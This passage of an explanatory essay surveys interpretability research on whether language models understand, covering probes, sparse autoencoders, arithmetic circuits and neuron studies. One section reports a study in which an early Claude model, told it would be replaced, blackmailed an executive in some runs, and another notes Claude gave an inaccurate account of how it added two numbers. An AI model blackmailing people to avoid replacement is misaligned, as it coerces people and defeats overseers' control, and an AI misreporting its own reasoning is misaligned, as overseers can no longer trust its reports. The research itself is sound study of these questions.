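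Attending to earlier tokens therefore can't always replace computation done in advance at their positions. In the two-string language, attending to "a" is enough. Here the later position needs a fact about each earlier token that takes a layer to compute, and a shallow network has no extra layer for that.

Small models trained on simple children's stories showed a similar effect. Their average loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with normal training, which corresponds to typical probabilities of about 4% and 8% for the correct token. Linear probes read grammatical features, such as parts of speech, about equally well from both models, so predicting the next token was evidently enough to teach simple grammar, but something else in the stories depended on pre-caching. In a model of the board game Othello, the pre-cached and shared signals also helped the model represent squares that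 didn't affect the next legal move, though less accurately than the squares that did.

Marking the tokens that follow an "A" doesn't amount to planning what to write. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu and colleagues (2024) suggest a simpler explanation for why activations often contain information about upcoming tokens. On their "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful for later ones. They found that transformers trained on artificial data can learn pre-caching, which means computing features specifically for later tokens. In natural language, breadcrumbs explained more, though pre-caching became more important as models grew.

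Rofin and colleagues found support for the breadcrumbs hypothesis in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They removed its features one at a time and compared the effects on the next prediction and on later ones. The features that mattered mainly for later predictions were, if anything, less useful for identifying the tokens up to five places ahead. Researchers have found planning in larger deployed models by other means, but a training signal from later tokens doesn't by itself show that a model plans.

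### A theorem about hidden concepts

The belief-state work started from known processes and looked for them in a network. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, try to prove in general that next-token prediction recovers the hidden causes of text. They suppose that a set of concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generates both the context x and the next token y:

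p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c)

The sum runs over every combination c of values that the concepts can take. The theorem concerns f(x), the final vector from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. Under certain conditions,

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b

The bracket lists, for each combination of concepts, the logarithm of its probability given the context. A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. If the only concept were the language of the text, and the context made Spanish 90% likely and English 10%, the list would be about (−0.11, −2.30). The model's vector would be a linear transformation of those two numbers.

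If language models represent concepts as directions, two inputs that differ in only one yes-or-no concept should have vectors that differ along a fixed direction, whatever else is in the text. For example, the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" should be close to "king" minus "queen". This would explain why simple tools work so well on language models, since a linear probe can detect such a direction and steering can add it.

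The result depends heavily on its conditions. The concepts must take discrete values and account for the entire connection between the context and the next token. The model must have learned the true next-token probabilities, which no real model does exactly. The vocabulary must be varied enough, which is a mild requirement that trained models almost certainly meet. The context and next token together must also leave almost no doubt about the concepts. The formula is exact when they leave none, and otherwise it needs two further conditions that limit how far changing the next token can shift the concepts' probabilities. These last conditions are much harder to accept, because real text is often ambiguous about what its writer had in mind.

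Even if all of these assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a model represents every concept. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, while a model's vector has only a few thousand numbers, so the linear transformation must lose information. The conference abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am* nevertheless describes it as invertible, which would mean that nothing is lost. The theorem also doesn't cover facts that matter only later in the text. In the two-string language, the final vectors at "a" and "b" can be identical, because both are used only to predict "c".

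Liu and colleagues tested one consequence of the theorem on several families of language models, using 27 pairs of inputs that each differ in a single concept. For each concept, they computed the difference between the two inputs' vectors and trained a linear classifier. Each classifier aligned with its own concept's difference vector and much less with the other 26. The alignment within each concept is unsurprising because the classifiers learned from the same pairs that supplied the differences. The weaker alignment with other concepts is more informative, but the test provides little evidence about whether the theorem's assumptions hold for ordinary text.

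### From an incentive to an actual model

Hinton and Sutskever are right that training on text rewards a model for representing what the text is about, at least where this improves its predictions. But a particular model may represent only part of it, because training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, shortcuts achieve some of the same improvement in prediction, and a fact that affects only a few tokens has little effect on the average loss.

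Hong (2026) proves in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* that a model's internal vector can contain everything needed to predict the next token perfectly and still be a poor guide to how the vector will change. In Hong's example, one part of the vector determines the next token, while another part drifts at random and has no effect on the output. The token loss is as low as it can be. Some experimental systems feed their vector back in for several steps before writing anything. If this model did that, its error in the drifting part would grow with each step, and after eight steps the expected squared error would be eight times as large as after one.

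Sutskever has also become more cautious about what training has achieved so far. In a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they have already recovered most of the process that produced their training text, but it doesn't refute his claim about what better prediction would require.

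For Mess3, researchers could calculate every belief an ideal observer should hold and check the network against those beliefs. They can't do this for a deployed model because nobody can write down the process that generates English, so they have to test for one specific thing at a time.

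## The case that models have real mechanisms but an uneven patchwork of them

Some researchers think the sceptics and the optimists are each right about part of a language model. In their view, training produces some mechanisms that deserve to be called a kind of understanding, along with many shortcuts that don't, and a model often uses both on the same problem. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this a "motley mix". They think asking which mechanisms produced a particular answer is more useful than asking whether models in general understand.

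### Three tiers of understanding

Many philosophers think that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. Beckmann and Queloz start from this idea and describe three tiers of understanding, which differ in what the model connects.

Conceptual understanding connects the different forms in which one thing can appear. To understand the Golden Gate Bridge in this way, a model needs a feature that responds to "Golden Gate Bridge", to "the colored bridge in SF" and to equivalents in other languages. The feature must reach its strongest values only for that bridge and must affect what the model writes. Anthropic found a feature like this in its model Claude 3 Sonnet.

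State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts. Being a mammal is part of being a cat, but the Golden Gate Bridge only happens to be in San Francisco, so a model has to learn that link separately. Beckmann and Queloz locate such links mainly in the MLP layers. In their simplified picture, one large weight joins a "Golden Gate Bridge" unit to an "in San Francisco" unit, so activating the first activates the second. Links like this stay fixed after training. They cite Othello-GPT as an example of a representation that changes with the situation. This small transformer was trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and its activations track the pieces on the board.

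Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. A child can know that 2 + 3 = 5 and that 4 + 1 = 5 without knowing how to add. To reach this tier, a model needs a circuit, which is a group of components that together carry out one computation. The circuit must give the right answer for a whole class of inputs, including ones that were not in the training data. The main example is a small network that learned a kind of addition.

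The evidence that models keep a changing picture of the world and learn rules comes mostly from small networks trained on a single task. It shows what a transformer can learn, but doesn't establish what a chatbot has learned.

### Blockhead

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that stores a huge table of inputs and suitable replies. It seems intelligent from the outside, but it only looks up each reply in the table. Beckmann and Queloz treat Blockhead as the extreme case of the view that language models only reproduce patterns in their training text.

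Since no real model could store every possible context, a sceptic is more likely to think of a model as a compressed Blockhead, which gets by on stored fragments and statistics about which words go together. Beckmann and Queloz think this no longer fits either, and one of their examples is a circuit called an induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in a text and the model has just read "Michael" again, the circuit makes "Jordan" more likely. It does so in two steps:

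1. An attention head in an early layer marks each token with the token that came before it, so "Jordan" carries a mark meaning "after Michael".
2. At the second "Michael", an attention head in a later layer looks for a token with that mark and copies it into the prediction.

The circuit also works on repeated strings of random tokens, which can't be in any table compiled from the training text. But Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding, because it copies a pattern without connecting any facts.

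They also accept that part of a language model resembles Blockhead, since models can recite some passages of their training text word for word. But a lookup table has to grow with the number of cases it covers, whereas researchers have watched small networks memorise their training examples and then become simpler as they replaced those examples with a rule.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, so 55 + 71 is 13 instead of 126. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary label, with nothing to indicate that 56 comes after 55. The researchers then used the trained network's weights and activations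 to work out how it got its answers.

The network turns each number into an angle. If a full circle stands for 113 steps, 55 becomes 175.2 degrees and 71 becomes 226.2 degrees. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

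The two angles add up to 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, the angle for 13. The network doesn't have to divide by 113 and find the remainder, because a full turn around the circle leads back to the same point.

To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate c a score, the cosine of the difference between the angle of the sum and the angle of c. The correct answer gets 1, the highest possible score. But 14 is only 3.2 degrees away and gets 0.998, so a single circle barely separates the two. The network therefore uses several circles at once, each multiplying all the angles by a different whole number k:

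score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

A faster circle separates neighbours better but gives similar scores to some numbers that are far apart. With k = 2, 69 and 70 score almost as well as the correct answer, 13. The trained network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the correct answer gets the top score on all five. If the circles count equally, 13 scores 5 in total and 14 scores about −2.

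Nanda and colleagues tested this account with ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its loss much worse, while removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions that carry the five cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 expected from guessing at random among 113 numbers.

For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the sums. The circuit for this method formed over the next 8,000 passes, though the network still did badly on sums it hadn't seen. Its accuracy on new sums jumped to nearly 100% only afterwards, as the memorised answers faded. Researchers call such a late jump "grokking". The networks never made this jump without weight decay or something similar. Weight decay penalises large weights, and the penalty was smaller for the circuit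 than for a list of memorised answers.

For thousands of training passes, the network contained a partly formed general rule but still failed on new problems. This weakens any argument that uses a model's mistakes to show what it lacks inside, including Marcus's argument that a model that makes illegal chess moves has no internal picture of the board.

Training can also produce mechanisms other than the circle method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same task. The network also learned only these sums, so it is not a language model.

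### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers found that the model uses parallel paths, rather than recalling a memorised sum or following the column method that children learn at school.

One path estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives about 92. Another path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. Neither path alone gives the answer, but together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

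The researchers checked this by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. The estimate of the size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit.

The last-digit path is a small lookup table, so it partly resembles Blockhead. But it needs only 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, while a table of all sums of two numbers below 100 would need 10,000. The model also uses this path in text that has little to do with arithmetic exercises. For example, the "6 plus 9" feature is active when the model fills in the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal Polymer. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998.

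The circle network also combines several partial results, but all five of its circles use the same formula. Claude's paths use different methods, and one produces only a rough estimate.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, and it doesn't match the paths they had traced. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do them without such a guide. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, so it can't rule out a carrying step elsewhere, but Claude's explanation still leaves out the rough estimate.

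One sum is a small sample of what a model does. Beckmann and Queloz also cite work by Merullo and colleagues, who looked for weights that matter a lot for a few inputs and very little for most. Removing these weights suppressed the model's ability to recite text word for word and answer factual questions from memory, but largely spared its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a supplied text. This suggests that memorised material and more general mechanisms are at least partly separate throughout a model.

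### Where a patchwork should fail

If a model's answer depends on which mechanisms a problem activates, a small change to a familiar problem may turn success into failure. Marcus expects such failures too, so brittleness alone doesn't favour the middle view over the sceptics'. But the middle view also predicts that the same model will be reliable on some problems and fragile on others, and that a failing model will sometimes contain a sound mechanism that other mechanisms outweigh. Someone who takes good prediction as a sign of understanding has less reason to expect either.

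*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains how to tell recall from reasoning by changing a question. A model that reasons should change its answer when an edit changes the question's meaning, and keep its answer when the question is only paraphrased. A model that recalls may repeat the old answer even after the meaning changes, or fail to give it after a paraphrase.

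*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) judges each problem separately, which fits the middle view. It considers only problems that a model always solves in their original form. The model's success on a problem counts as "robust" if no type of rewrite lowers its accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and as "spurious" if at least one type lowers it by 25 or more.

Beckmann and Queloz report that researchers found a circuit that correctly follows the form of a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion. But other mechanisms, which respond to whether the statements are plausible, can override it. Models are therefore less likely to accept a valid argument with the premise "all vegetations are institutions" than an equally valid one about apples and fruit.

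Models can fail on altered problems for reasons other than relying on recall of the original. In a standard test of whether someone can keep track of another person's beliefs, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it holds chocolate. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-3.5 passed tests like this but often failed once the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. When other researchers spelled out what a transparent bag lets a person see, many of the errors disappeared. The model may have been able to represent the character's belief but failed to work out what the character could see.

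Long addition gives clearer evidence of a patchwork. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from 2025 on adding pairs of random numbers of up to 100 digits and writing only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer, although models of this generation were winning medals in mathematics competitions. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

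In one kind of mistake, the model shifted one of the numbers sideways before adding. Most of GPT-5's mistakes were of this kind, and it did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokenizer cuts numbers into groups of three digits. Someone who had mastered the column method would have no reason to find 60 digits easier than 59.

The other kind was a wrong carry where a column added up to 9 or 10. A model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to predict each carry before it writes the columns that produce it. Bie and colleagues found that these errors behaved much like independent events, so LeCun's formula for accumulating errors fits them well if n counts only the columns that add up to 9 or 10. A version of Gemini that could run code did far better, because it usually used a short program to do the sum.

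Newer models cope better when a problem is presented differently. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, disguised mathematics competition problems in 13 ways, such as spelling every word backwards, and told the models how to undo the disguise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts. Among models with public weights, average accuracy fell by up to 54%. Some of these failures may have come from decoding the problems rather than solving them.

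### Replies from both sides

Sceptics can accept all of these findings and still deny that a patchwork of mechanisms amounts to understanding. François Chollet, who designed a test built on unfamiliar visual puzzles, distinguishes reusing learned "program templates" from actual reasoning. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a template such as the circle method can itself embody a grasp of structure. They call this crystallised understanding, because it is fixed once training ends, and contrast it with fluid understanding, the ability to work out a new rule on the spot. In 2025 they still judged models weaker at fluid understanding.

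A more basic objection follows from Bender and Koller's argument. The circle network received its numbers as 113 arbitrary labels, and it could have learned the task just as well if the researchers had shuffled the labels before training. Nothing in the network connects the label 13 with a quantity of thirteen things. The network represents how the labels relate to one another, which is enough for understanding as Beckmann and Queloz define it but is not meaning in Bender and Koller's sense.

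Optimists can answer that human minds are patchworks too. People rely heavily on mental shortcuts, and someone adding 36 and 59 in their head may well add 60 and take away 1. Optimists can also point to grokking, in which a small network replaced a memorised list with a rule, and suggest that further training will clear away more of the shortcuts in large models. But the small network dropped its list under a training penalty that discouraged keeping it. A large model has room for many mechanisms, so it is under less pressure to discard the poor ones.

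Beckmann and Queloz agree that people use shortcuts, but they think people can also override them and look for a few principles that explain many cases. Language models seem to lack this central control over their mechanisms. Some features register how confident the model is, but Beckmann and Queloz describe these as "scattered and isolated checks". They conclude that even a long record of correct answers can't show whether a model relies on sound principles or on many shortcuts, so such a record is less reason to trust a model than to trust a person.

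## Do models represent concepts, and do they use them?

Marcus says that language models have no real representation of a man or a boat, while Beckmann and Queloz say that one model has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Two people could look at the same activations and still disagree about whether a model represents a concept, unless they share a standard for what counts as representation.

### What counts as a representation

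Engineers often call any activation a "representation", and in that sense every neural network is full of them. Philosophers of cognitive science ask for more. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns their demands into three conditions that researchers can test. An activation represents a property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun, if

- it carries information about the property,
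- the model uses that information to do its task, and
- it could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding imagines that BERT, trained to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, mistakenly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. A researcher explains the error by saying that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation only makes sense if some activation in BERT represents parts of speech, affects the classification and was wrong for this word. The researcher could test the explanation by changing the activation to represent "waltzes" as a noun, which should make BERT label the sentence grammatical.

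The third condition is included because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that neither representing nor misrepresenting a property explains anything by itself. The paper also objects that Harding judges representation one task at a time, which makes the claims less general. Harding calls the conditions building blocks for a theory and doesn't insist that each one is necessary.

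Experimenters have had more trouble with the first two conditions, because they can easily find information in an activation but struggle to show that the model uses it.

### Controls for probes

High probe accuracy does not by itself show that a model represents a concept. If an activation identifies the word at its position, a powerful probe can memorise which words are nouns and score well even if the model does not represent nouns as a category.

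In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for whether a probe has simply memorised its task. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so that "cat" might always be tag 12 and "ran" always tag 31, and trained the same kinds of probe on those tags. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

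| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes identified parts of speech equally well, but the large network could have got most of its score by memorization. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes.

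The control can also change a conclusion about the model. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher on accuracy only because individual words are easier to identify there.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) used a control that a probe cannot beat by memorising vocabulary. Its small networks had to keep track of something through a sequence, such as whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. The control probes received labels from other sequences and stayed at 50% accuracy on the odd-or-even task, while the real probes reached almost 100%. On a harder task with a baseline of about 18%, the real probe on the transformer reached 94%.

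### Readable features in untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, need controls too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained these autoencoders on open Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and on copies of the same models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

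To score a feature, the researchers had a language model describe the text that activates it, then use that description to judge which marked tokens activate the feature. A feature scores well if its description is clear and accurate. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models.

A random network still gives the token "cat" the same starting vector every time it appears, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature for that token, which is easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

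In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random copies, they mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. A feature that responds to cats under several descriptions is therefore much better evidence of learning than a feature for the word "cat", which a random network could also have.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, think the whole field has this problem. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the people's emotions, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for how many it made. Méloux and colleagues cite work in which probes, sparse autoencoders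 and even causal methods gave plausible explanations of untrained networks. They want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives.

### Why interventions need controls as well

The usual reply to all this is to intervene, since steering, ablation and activation patching all put Harding's second condition to the test.

They also bear on the third. When a researcher adds a "French" direction to a model reading Spanish and the model answers that the text is French, the activation misrepresents the text and the error affects the answer. But the researcher caused that error. It would be better evidence if a model misrepresented something on its own and correcting the activation corrected the answer.

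Interventions can also mislead. Patching may activate dormant pathways that play no part in the model's normal behaviour, according to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026). Ablation can miss information that the model also carries elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* is subtitled "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Training a new probe after the ablation would show whether the information was still there.

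An intervention is most convincing when it comes with a comparison. For example, Srivastav's random vectors barely changed the language of the output when applied at the same strength.

### Computing a concept direction

The simplest way to find a direction for a concept is to subtract one average from another. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose a researcher wants a direction for fear. Two frightening passages give the activations (5, 2) and (3, 4), which average (4, 3). Two calm passages give (2, −1) and (0, −1), which average (1, −1). The difference is

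d = (4, 3) − (1, −1) = (3, 4)

This vector has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, 0.8).

To score a new passage, the researcher multiplies each number in its activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. An activation of (5, 1) scores 5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.8. The average frightening passage scores 4.8 and the average calm one −0.2, so the new passage looks frightening. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to an activation. Adding 5 times the direction to the calm activation (2, −1) gives (5, 3), which scores 5.4, above the frightening average.

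The resulting direction captures anything that differs between the two groups, not just fear. If every frightening passage were set at night and the others were not, the direction would partly represent night. Researchers use many passages on varied topics so that most accidental differences cancel out.

It also finds only the concepts that researchers thought to look for. To find others, they have to decompose the activations without knowing in advance which concepts they contain.

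### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

An obvious place to look for a concept is a single neuron, which in a transformer is one unit in an MLP. Each neuron produces one number, and the MLP adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal neuron for "blue". Its value would be large whenever the text has the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and raising or lowering that value would move the model's output towards or away from blue things.

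Early researchers found many neurons that looked nothing like this. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls the most famous one, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

Polysemanticity is an observation, and it could have several causes, as the LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses. Superposition is one proposed cause. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn to represent more features than they have neurons, by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, write the general idea as

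h = Σ aⱼcⱼ

The activation h is a sum of concept directions c, each multiplied by a strength a, and only a few concepts are present at once. For example, the activation for "Paris" might combine "France", "capital cities" and "art" but is unlikely to include "baseball".

Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, but a network could fit three concepts by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative numbers to zero, as many networks do, leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two concepts are present at that strength, their readings are 0.5 each, which is still usable. But if all three are present, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, just as it would be if none were present. Superposition therefore works only when few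 concepts are active together. This is plausible for language, since most passages are unrelated to most subjects.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. It has a long list of features, far more than the numbers in an activation. An encoder gives each feature a strength fᵢ, which can't be negative, and a decoder rebuilds the activation x from them:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each feature has a learned direction d, and b is a fixed vector. Training minimises

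L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activation exactly from the first two directions, with strengths 3 and 4 and a penalty of 7λ, or from the third alone, with strength 5 and a penalty of 5λ. The second penalty is smaller, so training favours features that account for a common pattern by themselves. Some autoencoders have no penalty and keep only the strongest few features. Heap and colleagues kept 32 features per activation, out of a list 64 times as long as the activation.

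This loss doesn't measure meaning, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) looked for the single feature that best separated the examples in each of many labelled datasets. Some of these features made sense, such as one active on references to women for a dataset on whether historical figures were male. Others had wrong automatic labels or were unrelated to the dataset's subject.

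Anthropic's work made the method well known. In October 2023 it reported finding features for uppercase text and DNA sequences, among other things, in a very small model. In 2024 it reported a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers set that feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model began describing itself as the bridge. This showed that the feature could change what the model writes, though only at a strength that ordinary text never produces.

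### Concepts shared across languages

Translation is a good test of whether a feature represents a concept, because it changes nearly every word while keeping the meaning. A feature tied to a particular word should stop activating when that word is translated.

The patching experiments by Dumas and colleagues had already shown that a model can determine the output language some layers before it determines what to say in it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and examined the features involved. Largely the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. These activated a feature for largeness, which language-specific features turned into "large", "grand" or the Chinese equivalent.

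The researchers then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", and the model gave a word for "small" in the language of the prompt. If each language had its own mechanism for opposites, a single replacement shouldn't have worked in all of them.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. The *Mechanistic Interpretability* survey finds the same general pattern in other work, with shared processing in the middle layers and more language-specific processing near the input and output. There would be no obvious reason for a system that had learned only which word forms go together in each language to share more of its features between languages as it grew.

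However, only some features are shared across languages. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found a feature that is active on the English phrase "living room" but inactive on the French equivalent. A researcher who tested it only on English text might have concluded that it represented the concept of a living room.

Researchers have also had mixed results from altering neurons that seem specific to one language. In some work the survey describes, changing fewer than 1% of neurons shifted the language of a model's output. In other experiments, changing such neurons did not reliably improve performance on tests in languages with little training data. So these neurons help determine which language the model writes in, but its competence in that language probably depends on how they work with the rest of the model. The survey also treats the popular idea that models translate everything into a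 kind of internal English as an unsettled hypothesis about particular models.

### Emotion concepts

Asking for the opposite of "small" is a short question with one answer, but Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) looked for concepts that affect longer and more consequential behaviour. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They ran the stories back through the model, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This is the method from the fear example, with every other emotion as the comparison group.

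One of their checks used almost no emotional language. A user says they have taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks whether to take more. The researchers changed only the number of milligrams. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active. A detector for frightened words would not have responded to the change in dose, which is alarming only to someone who knows about overdoses.

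The researchers tested whether the model uses these directions by steering it in a scenario where it works as a company's email assistant. The model learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero. A general disruption of the model's usual restraint would not explain these opposite effects.

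The activations usually tracked whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the text, including a fictional character's, so they don't amount to a lasting mood. The researchers also note that the activations don't show that the model feels anything. Still, this is among the best evidence about concepts that the field has. A direction computed from stories carried over to a medical question and a decision about blackmail, neither of which looks much like the stories. That is hard to explain if the model only combines forms that tend to occur together.

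### The dispute over neurons

Most of this work assumes that single neurons are too muddled to interpret, so researchers have to look for directions spread across many neurons. In October 2026, one of the people who had helped establish that assumption challenged it.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, worked on the early studies of polysemantic neurons in the image model InceptionV1 and now thinks that he and his colleagues misread those neurons. InceptionV1's later layers were hard to interpret because of faults in its design. When he retrained the model with standard improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

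Cammarata trained versions of the improved model over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller versions stood for broader categories. For example, a small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. If networks pack unrelated concepts together because they are short of neurons, as superposition implies, the smaller versions should instead have packed more unrelated concepts together.

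For language models, he estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is a pole. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He thinks many apparent mixtures are offshoots of one idea. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters in a row. He concedes that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing.

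In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest, though some were truly polysemantic.

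They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then tested the descriptions. Another model used them to tell passages where a neuron fired from random text, and was right 95% of the time. That is a fairly easy test, since even an imprecise description is enough to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its activations, token by token, with ones predicted from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the repairable damage.

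Two replies appeared on LessWrong within weeks. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the results were based on. Researchers want to understand models partly to anticipate strange behaviour, so a description of a model has to stay accurate on nonsense, on attempts to trick the model and on patterns new to the model. It should also be more useful than reading the prompt.

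inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Someone who wants to explain one prediction by listing the neurons behind it has a harder job with the bigger model, even if every neuron on the list is readable.

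The mixture-of-experts design may also make the neurons look more selective than they are. When a router sends similar tokens to the same expert, the neurons there only ever receive a narrow range of text. inneratom-ai found signs of this in two models, but hasn't yet checked the model that Goodfire studied or tested Cammarata's figure of 90%.

### What a neuron adds to the model

The Goodfire researchers and their critics mostly study when a neuron fires and how strongly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what the neuron contributes when it fires.

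One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to output the word "John". Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks as muddled as the cat-and-car neuron, and an automatic description based on when it fires doesn't include "John" at all.

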